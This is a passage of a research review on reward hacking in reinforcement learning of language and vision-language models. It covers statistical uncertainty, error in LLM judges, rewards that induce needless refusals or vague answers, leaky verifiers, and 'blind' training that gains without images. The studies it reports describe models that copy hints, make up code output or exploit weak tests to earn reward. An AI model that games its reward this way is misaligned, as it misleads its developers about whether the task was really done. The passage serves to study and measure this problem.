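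| Observed hacking rate | 95% interval | Clear difference near this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 42.6% | 37.2% to 48.0% | 7.7 points |
| 25.5% | 20.7% to 30.3% | 6.8 points |
| 11.9% | 8.4% to 15.4% | 5.0 points |

The 17.1-point difference between 42.6% and 25.5% is clear because its margin of error is 7.2 points either way. The 2.2-point difference between 25.5% and 27.7%, which comes up again in the debate over visual evidence, is smaller than its margin of error of 6.8 points.

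Bowyer and colleagues warn that the usual formula gives confidence intervals that are too narrow for small tests, and they recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. With 320 questions, the choice of formula makes little difference. The Wilson interval for 11.9% runs from 8.8% to 15.9%.

NRFR is less precise because it uses only some of the questions. If the proxy rises on 160 of the 320 questions, an NRFR near 45% has a margin of 7.7 points. The gap between NRFR and RHR would then have a margin of about 5.4 points, so even the narrower claim that reward increases are more common with hacks needs a gap of at least that size. The margin for ROG depends on how much the individual differences vary. If their standard deviation were 3 points on the 10-point scale, the margin would be about 0.33, and an ROG of +0.2 would be hard to tell from zero.

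Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise because some of the variation in difficulty cancels out. The precision depends on how many questions changed category. A 2.2-point difference is about seven questions out of 320. If seven responses became hacks and none improved, chance would produce a result that lopsided only about 1.6% of the time. If 34 became hacks and 27 improved, the net change would still be seven, but the margin of error would be 4.8 points. The four-way table gives both counts, so it also helps in judging sampling error.

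The formula also treats the questions as independent. Yao and colleagues' questions come from four benchmarks, and questions from the same benchmark may resemble each other, which can make scores vary more. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) reports that scores from 100 school maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem used a different template, and 9.2 points when there were ten templates with ten problems from each.

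A common approximation multiplies the standard error by

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of questions from each source and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same source. In Qiu's analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, the median share of variation that lay between sources was 0.034. If the same figure applied to four safety benchmarks with 80 questions each, the margin around 42.6% would grow from 5.4 to about 10 points. That is only an illustration, because the real correlation may differ. It also applies to conclusions about safety questions in general, and not to conclusions about these four benchmarks alone.

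These calculations leave out differences between training runs. The same recipe with a different random seed produces a slightly different model, and only repeated training shows how much the hacking rate varies.

### What a mistaken judge does to the figures

A judge's mistakes matter most when hacks are rare. Let $\theta$ be the true hacking rate. Sensitivity is the share of real hacks that the judge labels as hacks, and specificity is the share of sound responses that it labels as sound. The expected observed rate is

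$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\theta)$$

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. These are not measured values for Yao and colleagues' oracle. An observed hacking rate of 42.6% then implies a true rate of 40.8%, but an observed rate of 11.9% implies a true rate of only 2.4%. At that lower true rate, the judge would label about 38 of 320 responses as hacks, and about 31 of those labels would be false alarms.

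The correction would lower the best model's estimated hacking rate from about one question in eight to about one in forty, and widen the gap between the two models from 30.7 to 38.4 points.

The correction adds uncertainty because researchers have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from examples labelled by people. If they had 100 real hacks and 100 sound responses, and the judge got 90 of each right, Lee and colleagues' method would give an interval of about 32% to 49% for the higher rate and 0% to about 10% for the lower one.

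The accuracy of a realistic judge varies a lot with the task. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), two judges that label hacking agreed with people in 48 of 60 comparisons. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests AI agents on machine learning tasks, each of two judges matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases, but the researchers had deliberately concentrated on difficult cases.

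Images add further problems for judges. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that access to the image improved judges' performance by less than 5% on two benchmarks. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), a GPT-4o judge found only 7% of the invented content that people had marked in descriptions of scientific figures. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) found that judges without a reference answer caught 24% to 34% of safety violations.

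Judges can also overcount failures. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) studied responses that describe a picture the model has not received. People found this failure in 24.6% of the responses they checked, while two judges reported rates of 39.0% and 49.0%.

The correction could move Yao and colleagues' rates in either direction. If a judge had a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed rate of 11.9% would be corrected to 27.6%. The same values would turn 42.6% into 150%, which is impossible, so they can't describe the oracle's performance on that model. Needless refusals are probably easier to recognise than invented details, especially with a reference answer to compare. Checking a sample of the oracle's labels against human labels would show how large its errors are.

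Such a check should include responses from each model being compared, because the correction divides by $J$, which measures how informative a verifier is, and $J$ can differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened that apparent deficit to 33 points. The judge's $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

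A judge could also have different error rates for an SFT baseline and the model trained from it, and so report a change where there was none. For example, training under R1 might produce short refusals that are easy to spot, while training with keyword rewards might produce detailed responses whose faults are harder to see. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and $J$ for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when $J$ is low or differs between models.

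### Comparing a model with itself

WR has a further problem, because some responses will score lower by chance even if training has no effect. Most language models can give different responses to the same question. Suppose a researcher samples the SFT baseline twice and has the oracle compare the two sets. Neither set should be better on average. If the oracle gives equal scores to a share $t$ of the pairs, the expected WR is

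$$\text{WR}_{\text{unchanged}} = \frac{1-t}{2}$$

An unchanged model would have a WR of 35% if 30% of pairs tied, and 26.4% if about 47% tied. Yao and colleagues report a WR of 26.4% for the 32B model trained under R2 and conclude that over a quarter of its responses got worse. But readers can't interpret that figure without the share of ties or, better, the WR from comparing the baseline with its own resamples.

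A WR above 50% is harder to explain this way, since an unchanged model should not exceed 50% on average. Under R1, the 32B model's WR was 54.9%. With 320 questions, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so this figure alone is borderline evidence of decline. The evidence would be stronger if many of the other pairs were ties, because then few responses would have improved.

Always choosing the most likely next word removes the randomness of sampling, but a tiny change to the model can still alter the wording and therefore the score. In that case, a second baseline fine-tuned with a different random seed would be a better control.

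The comparison could also be biased because Yao and colleagues' prompt labels one response "SFT" and the other "RL", and always presents the SFT response first. The oracle could favour a position, as the *MJ1* judge did, or be influenced by associations about what reinforcement learning does to a model. Removing the labels and running each comparison in both orders would reduce this risk. A test with resampled baseline responses should use the same format, so that it includes any remaining bias.

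Random variation also affects the table of new and old failures. If a baseline hacks with a probability of 20% on every question and a researcher samples it twice, 16% of questions will go from sound to hack and another 16% will go the other way. All of the apparent new failures will be noise, because the model hasn't changed. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the number of such changes found when comparing the baseline with itself, or by sampling each question several times from both models and comparing how often each one hacks.

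Repeated sampling also makes small differences easier to detect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates variation due to the choice of questions from variation between a model's responses to the same question. In paired comparisons, the variation between responses was usually larger, and averaging over several responses reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the smallest statistically significant difference was about 11 points with one response per problem and no pairing. With pairing and averaging, it fell to between 2 and 4 points.

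## Do outcome-only rewards create failures or leave old ones in place?

Some rewards seem to create failures. Yao and colleagues' outcome-only reward (R1) probably made their smallest model worse, although short, vague answers may explain as much of the damage as the needless refusals that Yao and colleagues emphasise. Other flawed rewards do little harm. In one coding experiment, a model trained with tests that accepted many wrong programs did about as well as one trained with stricter tests. The harm depends largely on how easily a model can find a loophole and whether one trick works for every question.

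### What R1 pays for

R1 starts with a score $b$ for the decision to refuse or answer:

| Question | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

It then adjusts for length and repetition. For a response of $n$ words,

$$r_{R1} = b - 0.01\,n + 0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[n>5] - 0.3\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{repetitive}]$$

A response is repetitive if the number of different tokens is less than 30% of the total.

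The scorer has the risk label but the model does not, so the model has to estimate the risk. If a question is risky with probability $p$ and otherwise benign, refusing earns $3p - 1.5(1-p) = 4.5p - 1.5$ on average, and answering earns the negative of that. Refusing therefore scores higher whenever $p$ is above 1/3. On ambiguous questions, refusing scores 1.5 more than answering, whatever the picture shows. Yao and colleagues designed this imbalance deliberately, and they explain the hacking under R1 mainly as over-refusal.

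GRPO weakens that explanation for the clean data. It compares only responses to the same question and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards, so a 6-point gap on a risky question and a 3-point gap on a benign one produce the same advantages. A model that couldn't tell the questions apart would be pushed towards refusing overall only if refusal scored higher on more than half of them. Refusal scores higher on 36% of the clean training questions and 56% of the set that includes ambiguous ones.

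R1 also rewards brevity. These are its scores for four responses to a benign question:

| Response | Words | R1 score |
|---|---|---|
| "This picture shows several everyday objects." | 6 | 1.54 |
| A full, correct answer | 60 | 1.00 |
| A full, wrong answer | 60 | 1.00 |
| "I'm sorry, I cannot answer that." | 6 | −1.46 |

GRPO can give a half-point difference for length as much weight as the 3 points that depend on whether the model refuses, just as it can magnify a small format bonus. If all eight responses in a group answer a benign question, four in 20 words and four in 60, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four had answered and four had refused at equal length. Once the model reliably answers benign questions, length is almost the only thing it can still learn from R1.

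### What happened to the smallest model

During training on the clean questions, the 2-billion-parameter model's reward rose steadily while the oracle's scores for its answers fell. The reward-oracle gap (ROG), the mean change in oracle score from the SFT baseline, reached −0.98 on the 10-point scale. The reward hacking rate (RHR) was 42.6%, or about 136 of the 320 test responses. Only 81 test questions are risky, so at least 55 of the hacks were on benign ones. Most of the other hacks were probably on benign questions too, if the oracle followed its instructions not to count correct refusals.

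A fall of 0.98 is too large to be due to sampling error. For the margin of error to be that large, the individual score differences would need a standard deviation of about 9 points, on a scale where no response's score can change by more than 10.

Further training doesn't explain the fall either. When Yao and colleagues trained the same baseline on the same questions with the answer-aware reward (R2), ROG was +0.21 and RHR was 25.5%. R2 has the same length penalty, but it gives up to 3 points for words shared with the reference answer, which easily outweighs the penalty. The comparison is good evidence that R1 caused the decline, though part of the gap may arise because training with R2 makes the model write like the reference answers that the oracle reads.

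The number of new failures is less certain. If the R2 model hacked about as often as the baseline, R1 raised the hacking rate by about 17 percentage points. The increase was smaller if R2 repaired some old failures.

As the previous section explained, a newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) higher than RHR doesn't show that the failures are new, though Yao and colleagues rely on NRFR to show this. NRFR is the hacking rate among questions on which the proxy reward rose. It exceeded RHR for the 2B and 32B models under both R1 and R2, by a smaller margin under R2.

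NRFR under R1 was higher than RHR, which fits short, vague answers better than new refusals of benign questions. Under R1, NRFR leaves out almost all such refusals on clean data, so it should tend to fall below RHR if they made up most of the hacks. Shortened versions of old refusals could also raise NRFR, and so could stock refusals of risky questions if the oracle wrongly counted them. Sorting the hacks into refusals and vague answers would show how much each contributed.

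### Adding ambiguous questions

Yao and colleagues also trained and tested models on sets that included ambiguous questions. Under R1, RHR was higher on these sets at both of the sizes they discuss:

| Model | Clean | With ambiguous questions | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 48.1% | +5.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 4B | 33.2% | 39.3% | +6.1 points | 6.7 points |

The margins treat the two test sets as separate samples, and neither difference is clear on its own. The rate rose at all four model sizes under R2, so the increase is probably real, but these comparisons reuse the same questions and are not independent.

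The cause is harder to establish because the training questions and the test questions changed together. If the 2B model's hacking rate on benign and risky questions stayed at 42.6%, a rate of 58% on the 182 ambiguous test questions would raise the total to 48.1%. For the 4B model, the corresponding rate on ambiguous questions would be about 50%. In that case, ambiguous questions would be easier to fail, and training on them need not have made the model worse at the others. Testing both versions of each model on the same clean questions would separate the two effects.

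The questions themselves seem to account for much of the increase, although Yao and colleagues call it "a reward design failure, not a data difficulty failure". R1 does have a design flaw, since it rewards refusing ambiguous questions more than answering them, even though the reference responses answer them. But R2 removes that incentive by scoring refusals of ambiguous questions below answers, and the 2B model's rate still rose by 5.1 points, almost as much as under R1.

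### A reward for format alone

In a separate experiment on chart questions, Yao and colleagues rewarded the 2B model only for its format. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its own. The format reward therefore left most of the old wrong answers in place without increasing their total number. The oracle's rating of the responses still fell, though less than it did under R1.

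Yao and colleagues also compare "reward efficiency", the gain in accuracy per unit of reward. It was 0.172 for the format reward and between 0.724 and 0.769 for answer-aware rewards. These figures are hard to interpret because the rewards use different scales. Doubling every score would halve the efficiency but leave GRPO's advantages unchanged. A reward that includes credit for correct answers will also tend to rise with accuracy.

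This doesn't refute the view that an imperfect verifier can be good enough, because that view applies only when $J$ is positive. Under R1, $J$ is about zero among answers to benign questions, apart from the effect of length, and negative for the decision to refuse ambiguous questions. A fairer test needs a reward that is sometimes wrong but still favours correct answers.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

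*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* provides such a test for code. It uses MBPP, a collection of short Python programming tasks with about three tests each. These tests are leaky, meaning that some wrong programs pass them. A stricter version, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task. In each of five pairs of runs, two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model were trained with GRPO on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with no KL penalty to keep them close to the original model. The only difference was that one copy was rewarded using the original tests and the other using the extra tests.

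The study's main comparison, fixed in advance, was whether training with leaky tests would lower the model's performance on 292 new tasks by 1.5 percentage points or more. Models trained with strict tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with an upper bound of 0.75. Both versions improved on the original model. The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but there was no corresponding measurable difference on new tasks.

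An audit of all 2,821 rewarded responses that failed the extra tests found that about 48% contained wrong code. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faults in the extra tests or invalid test inputs. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to suspect code. Even so, the share of rewarded responses that failed the extra tests hardly changed during training, going from 14.5% to 15.2%.

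*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* argues that training selected errors the model already made. The study tested this by sampling the untrained versions of three models on 11 tasks that kept producing false positives. On nine of these tasks, accepted wrong programs from the untrained models gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as those from the trained models.

Two other model families, DeepSeek-Coder and Llama, gave similar results, and 800-step runs with both showed no growth in the errors. The longer runs were sensitive enough to make this convincing for DeepSeek-Coder, but the Llama runs had less than an even chance of detecting a rise of about four points. All the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, so larger models on longer tasks could behave differently. The average may also hide harm on some kinds of task. In the original model family,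 the leaky tests lowered scores by about 1.6 points on new tasks whose original tests were leaky, but in DeepSeek-Coder the difference was in the opposite direction.

### When many questions accept the same wrong answer

A wrong program that passes the tests for one task usually fails the tests for another. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) examined what happens when the same wrong answer passes on many problems. They trained a tiny model, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong number. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong number, which kept the verifier's error rate fixed because each problem always had exactly one wrong answer that passed.

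Every problem uses the same model weights, so an update for one problem can change the answers to others. Let $u$ be the share of problems that accept a given wrong answer and $V$ the share of all responses that the verifier accepts. When the wrong answer appears on a problem that accepts it, it earns 1, which is $1-V$ above average. On any other problem it earns 0, which is $V$ below average. If the model gives that answer equally often on every problem, and all the problems influence each other equally, the net push is proportional to

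$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

In the main experiment, $V$ started at about 0.475. A wrong answer accepted on 75% of problems would therefore spread at first, then decline once the acceptance rate passed 75%. One accepted on only a single problem would be pushed down from the start. Li and colleagues warn that this formula covers only one of several influences, so it suggests a direction but doesn't predict the final result.

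The main measure was the hack fraction, the chance that an accepted response is wrong. It was about 13% before reinforcement learning. GRPO lowered it by about 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong answer, and raised it by about 66 points when all 64 problems shared one. The effect switched from a decrease to an increase when roughly 27% of problems shared the wrong answer.

The contrast was weaker with another training method, which used exact averages instead of sampled responses. The hack fraction ended at 2.5% when each problem accepted a different wrong answer and 16% when the problems shared one, but the 16% figure was too variable to distinguish from the starting level. At the largest step sizes with this method, even a wrong answer that only one problem accepted became more common.

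Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model to check that the shared weights were the cause. Hacking then no longer depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer.

They also compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted both kinds of error. One made it reject the wrong answer it had accepted on every problem, and the other made it reject the 64 wrong answers it had accepted on one problem each. Both repairs eliminated the same number of mistaken acceptances, so a developer could not have used the overall error rate to decide which to make first. Accuracy ended at 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second, and the gap grew to 38 points with a larger step size.

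### A trick that works on every prompt

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reports a similar effect in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace six digits according to a rule and write out the resulting 12-digit string, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and at least one mistake in the others, so copying the hint always earned the reward for a wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers.

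Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of responses the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five runs.

When this training began, the verifier accepted all correct answers and about 56% of wrong ones, so $J$ was about 0.44. By the end, it accepted more than 99% of wrong answers and $J$ was close to zero, because the model had learned to make the mistakes the verifier accepted, as in the earlier template example. This is stronger evidence against relying on $J$ than the R1 results are, because the reward initially favoured correct answers.

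Moya and colleagues explain the decline by separating two effects. Let $a$ be the share of responses the verifier accepts and $h$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then $a(1-h)$. It falls when

$$a\,\frac{dh}{dt} > (1-h)\,\frac{da}{dt}$$

The left side is the loss from accepted responses becoming less reliable, and the right side is the gain from more responses being accepted. $h$ rose from about 56% to almost 98%. If it had stayed at about 56%, the rise in acceptance would have lifted correctness to about 44%.

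Another version of the experiment audited about a quarter of the accepted responses for correctness and gave the results to the training algorithm. Starting from the same model, training then raised correctness to 95.2%. This shows that the model could learn the task, and that the incomplete reward, rather than further training itself, had made it worse.

### Why the results differ

The leaky tests and the hint differ in how widely a single trick works. Li and colleagues suggest that this explains much of the disagreement between earlier studies, though they have not tested this on those studies' models. Their small multiplication model doesn't match the code results exactly. Its errors confined to one problem usually declined, whereas the share of accepted programs that failed the extra tests stayed roughly level. A likely reason is that the small model had some chance of giving any two-digit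 number on any problem, so training on other problems could make a wrong number less likely. A model asked to reverse a string is very unlikely to write a wrong sorting program, so training on string reversal does little to discourage sorting errors.

How often the model already uses a trick also matters. Moya and colleagues varied this in a simpler setting, where a small neural network chose among fixed responses. When 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

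A widespread trick doesn't always make answers worse, though. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, "Certainly" and "python" each earned the reward on every question, but only "python" destroyed the model's accuracy. A model can write "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but the model rewarded for "python" learned to write code and invent its output instead of calculating.

The researchers measured this difference with what they call the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a perfect verifier would have given to responses containing a trigger. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to make accuracy collapse, while those with a positive one tended to stop improvement early. Rare triggers with a positive conditional advantage could also spread, because the model learned them alongside correct answers.

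| Accepted mistake | Where it works | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| A program that passes weak tests | Usually one task | Its share of rewarded responses stayed about level |
| A wrong product accepted for one problem | One problem in 64 | It usually became rarer |
| A wrong product accepted for every problem | All 64 problems | It spread widely under GRPO |
| A copied hint | Every prompt | It replaced almost all correct answers |
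| Code with invented output ("python") | Every question | It replaced almost all correct answers |

R1 has more in common with the last three rows. A short, vague answer gets almost full marks on any benign question, and a model needs no new skill to write one. This answer also replaces the specific one the oracle checks for. When the training set includes ambiguous questions, a stock refusal is another easy shortcut because it gets the highest score on every ambiguous or risky question.

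The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Yao and colleagues make about imperfect rewards in general. R1 probably created failures because it left an easy trick available on most questions. Retraining the 2B model without the length penalty would test this. The hacking rate on clean questions should fall substantially if brevity is the main cause. If it stays near 42.6%, over-refusal is the more likely explanation.

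## Do models rewarded for right answers learn to use the image?

A final-answer reward closes the loophole that R1 left open, because a vague answer earns nothing. But a lucky guess still earns as much as a careful reading of the picture. To measure this effect, researchers have trained models with the pictures hidden. In maths and physics, small models trained this way often improved at least half as much as usual. Models do rely on pictures during testing, but they did so before reinforcement learning too. Rewarding right answers therefore seems to improve a model's reasoning more than its use of the image.

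### Training with the pictures hidden

In blind training, researchers blank out, swap or remove the training images and leave the questions, reference answers and reward unchanged. They then test the model with real images. Any improvement must have come from something other than the training images, so blind training is a control for ordinary training.

The control shows how much a model can gain without pictures, but not how an ordinarily trained model made its gain, because two models can reach the same score by improving on different questions.

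Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, ran GRPO on two Qwen2.5-VL models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training set was Geometry3K, whose 2,100 training problems each pair a diagram with a short text, and the reward checked the answer and the format. Some copies of each model trained on the real diagrams, some on blank images and some on diagrams from other problems. Another copy kept the right diagrams, but the researchers deleted the conditions and the question from the text. These are the average scores on four visual maths benchmarks, with real images at test:

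| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| Real images | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| Blank images | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Images from other problems | 42.5% | 54.2% |
| Real images, question text deleted | 42.3% | 53.5% |

Training with blank images gave the 3B model about half the gain it got from training with the right diagrams, and gave the 7B model 86% of it. The 7B model did best after training with the wrong diagrams, but the 0.7-point lead is too small to show that wrong diagrams are better than right ones, and repeated training runs might reverse it.

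The pattern held for two other training sets. On MMR1-V0, a mixture of 7,000 visual maths problems, training with blank images produced 83% of the ordinary gain for the 3B model and 88% for the 7B model. On CLEVR, which asks about scenes of simple objects, it produced 72% of the ordinary gain for the 3B model and slightly more than the ordinary gain for the 7B model.

One of the benchmarks, MathVerse, sorts its questions by how much of the information is in the text. For the 7B model trained on Geometry3K, the gains were largest where the text contained the most:

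| Question type | Score before training | Change with real images | Change with blank images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text dominant | 54.8% | +5.0 | +3.9 |
| Text lite | 48.7% | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| Vision intensive | 45.9% | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Vision dominant | 45.8% | +1.7 | +1.4 |

The smaller changes may be noise, but a model that had learned to read diagrams better should have improved most in the bottom two rows. The result fits the earlier finding by Zhang, Qiu and colleagues that reinforcement learning reduced reasoning errors far more than errors in reading the image.

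### The gap between text and pictures

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEEPHYS PRO*, built a more direct test of whether training improves the reading of pictures. It presents each of 1,000 physics problems in four versions:

1. The text describes everything.
2. A diagram shows the layout of the system, such as the wiring of a circuit, and the text gives the values.
3. The diagram also shows the labels and values.
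4. A single image contains the whole problem, including a handwritten question.

On 200 of the problems, high-school students scored 54% on the first version and 56% on the last, so the picture versions aren't harder for people. Fifteen AI models averaged 49.2% on the first and 35.8% on the last. The largest drop came when the values moved into the diagram.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 8,000 other physics problems. They had used GPT-5-mini to select problems that need their images. They trained one copy with the real images and another with black ones.

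| Training | All in text | All in one image | Gap | Picture score as a share of text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 6.4% | 3.5 points | 65% |
| Real images | 18.3% | 10.8% | 7.5 points | 59% |
| Black images | 20.9% | 13.0% | 7.9 points | 62% |

The gap roughly doubled under both kinds of training, though it should have shrunk if better reading of pictures had driven the improvement. This doesn't show that the model became worse at reading pictures. Its text score also roughly doubled, and the share of that score it lost when problems moved into an image changed little (last column), so it lost more points as it improved. The real images gave the model no visible help in closing the gap. The blind model's leads of two to three points are too small to mean much, since the margin of error would be three to four points with 800 problems, the size of the benchmark's main test set.

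Real images mattered more on PhyX and OlympiadBench, two other benchmarks used to test physics, where ordinary training clearly beat blind training for the same model. On the maths benchmarks MathVerse and MMK12, blind training often achieved much of the gain from ordinary training, and sometimes all of it. These comparisons use the best score from each run, which favours lucky fluctuations, but many of the gains are too large for luck to explain.

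A model could also gain points by learning to put its answer in the required format. Xiang and colleagues checked for this by counting only the improvement after the format reward had reached 90%. After that point, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 21.2 points on MMK12 when trained with real images and 19.1 when trained with black ones. On MathVerse, real images more than doubled the gain, from 3.9 points with black images to 9.6.

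### How a set of questions gives away its answers

A model can learn from problems that need a picture even when the picture is missing. Xiang and colleagues explain that one problem may be unanswerable without its picture, but thousands of them share patterns in their answer options, wording, formulas and typical values that a model can learn.

*Thinking with Deltas* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a trained model tested without pictures. One question asks for the area of a shaded parallelogram in a square with a perimeter of 20. The model calculated 12.5, found that it wasn't an option, and chose 25, which was correct. Another question gives two angles of 35° and 40° between parallel lines and asks for a third. Given a blank image, the model subtracted both from 180° and got 105°, which was also correct. There are only a few natural ways to combine two angles, so a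 model that tries a common one will often be right.

GRPO can work even when few responses are correct. Before training, the 3B model in the study by Zhang and colleagues answered 7.6% of Geometry3K questions correctly with blank images. At that rate, up to a third of its groups of five responses would contain a correct one. If exactly one of the five is correct, that response gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5, ignoring the format reward. Groups with no correct response have almost no effect on training.

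Such a response could teach the model a guessing habit, such as choosing a typical value, or it could teach the model to set up an equation properly, which would also help on questions with pictures. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because their blind-trained models were not clearly better than the ordinarily trained ones at answering without pictures. With blank test images, the blind-trained 3B model scored 25.5% and the ordinarily trained one 26.1%. At 7B, the scores were 31.5% and 30.7%.

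That comparison can't rule out guessing, since both models trained on the same text and could have learned the same habits. Xiang and colleagues also deleted some or all of the text. With a quarter of it gone, Qwen3-VL-4B still gained up to 26.6 points on MathVerse and 19.0 on MMK12 from blind training. With all of it gone, the gains fell to almost nothing on MathVerse and less than one point on MMK12. This confirms that most of the gain comes from the text. It doesn't show whether the model learned to guess or got better at reasoning through practice, because a model with neither text nor picture has nothing to reason about.

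Deleting one kind of text at a time is more informative. In maths, part of the gain clearly came from the answer options, which suggests some guessing. In physics, the gain remained after most of these deletions, such as removing only the numbers or only the formulas, so no single clue explains it.

The patterns can be strong enough for a model to score very well without any images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter text-only model on ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On the held-out test questions, the model beat every leading multimodal model it was compared with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. This was not reinforcement learning, but a final-answer reward on the same questions would reinforce the same patterns.

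### Do trained models still use the picture?

Unlike hiding images during training, hiding them at test time shows whether a trained model relies on them, regardless of how it learned to.

Gao and colleagues report that trained models hardly use the image. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with images and removed them only for the test. Trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the model averaged 55.8% on six benchmarks with images and 56.3% with text only. With GRPO, its score fell from 62.0% with images to 58.3% without them. The researchers call this reward hacking and describe the result as a "blind reasoner".

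Zhang and colleagues found much larger drops when they blanked the test images:

| Model | With test images | With blank images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B before training | 39.7% | 23.8% | 15.9 points |
| 3B after ordinary training | 44.7% | 26.1% | 18.6 points |
| 7B before training | 50.9% | 29.2% | 21.7 points |
| 7B after ordinary training | 53.5% | 30.7% | 22.8 points |

The two studies are hard to reconcile. On the MathVista benchmark, Zhang and colleagues' GRPO-trained 7B model lost 36.6 points when the images were blank, while Gao and colleagues' lost only 0.7, although both groups started from the same model. Differences in training data and scoring could explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. Before reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues' model lost 15.4 points when they masked only parts of the images. For the trained model to lose only 0.7 points with blank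 images, reinforcement learning would have had to remove nearly all of that dependence.

One of their examples, a question about a chart of four items sold in two shops, adds to the doubt. Given a blank image, the model listed the same eight sales figures that it read from the actual chart. Gao and colleagues call the figures hallucinated, but a model making up numbers would almost never match all eight. The model may have memorised the question or been given the chart by mistake. The researchers also used another model to shorten the printed responses, which could have introduced the match. Until someone repeats the test, it is safer to rely on the larger drops.

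The larger drops show that these models use images, but not that reinforcement learning taught them to, since most of the dependence was there before it. Training increased the drop by 2.7 points at 3B and by about one point at 7B. Even that increase may not come from the training images, because *Same Reward, Different Skills* found that blind training can teach models something that helps only when they have an image at test time.

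Newer and larger models can depend much more heavily on pictures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 522 visual tasks, with three attempts at each. The model scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. Without them, it passed only four tasks on all three attempts, and many of its other successes were on questions with two possible answers.

How much a model seems to need images also depends on the test. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models from 2025 on six widely used benchmarks with the images removed, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. That ratio includes lucky guesses. For example, a model that scores 80% with images and 60% without keeps 75% of its accuracy, but if random guessing would score 25%, it keeps only 64% of its accuracy above chance.

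There is fairly consistent evidence that rewarding models for right answers teaches them little about using the images in questions about several images. *ASTERISM* compared 22 public variants of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, most of them trained with reinforcement learning, on questions that need more than one image. None gained more than 1.6 points over the original model.

### When is it hacking?

Blind gains are not in themselves reward hacking, because the model is still doing the task. A model trained on geometry problems without their diagrams may get better at algebra, and then do better on a test that includes the diagrams. It has learned from the text, which may disappoint developers who wanted better vision.

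A model is reward hacking when it is given a picture it needs but answers from the options or typical values instead. A researcher can test for this with the paired images described earlier, which share a question but have different correct answers.

The question must also require the picture. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the model must identify which of several statements about making ammonia is incorrect. A model with enough knowledge of chemistry can do this without the picture, so a correct text-only answer isn't evidence of hacking.

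By this standard, the results from both Zhang and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues look mostly like learning from text. The gains appear on tests with real pictures, and Zhang and colleagues' models still depended on those pictures. The role of answer options in the maths experiments suggests that some hacking occurs as well, but neither study measured how much. The distinction also depends on what developers want. A model that names the most likely diagnosis from a patient's age and symptoms may often be right, but if a doctor asked it to read the scan, it hasn't done what the doctor asked.

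### Answering questions about missing pictures

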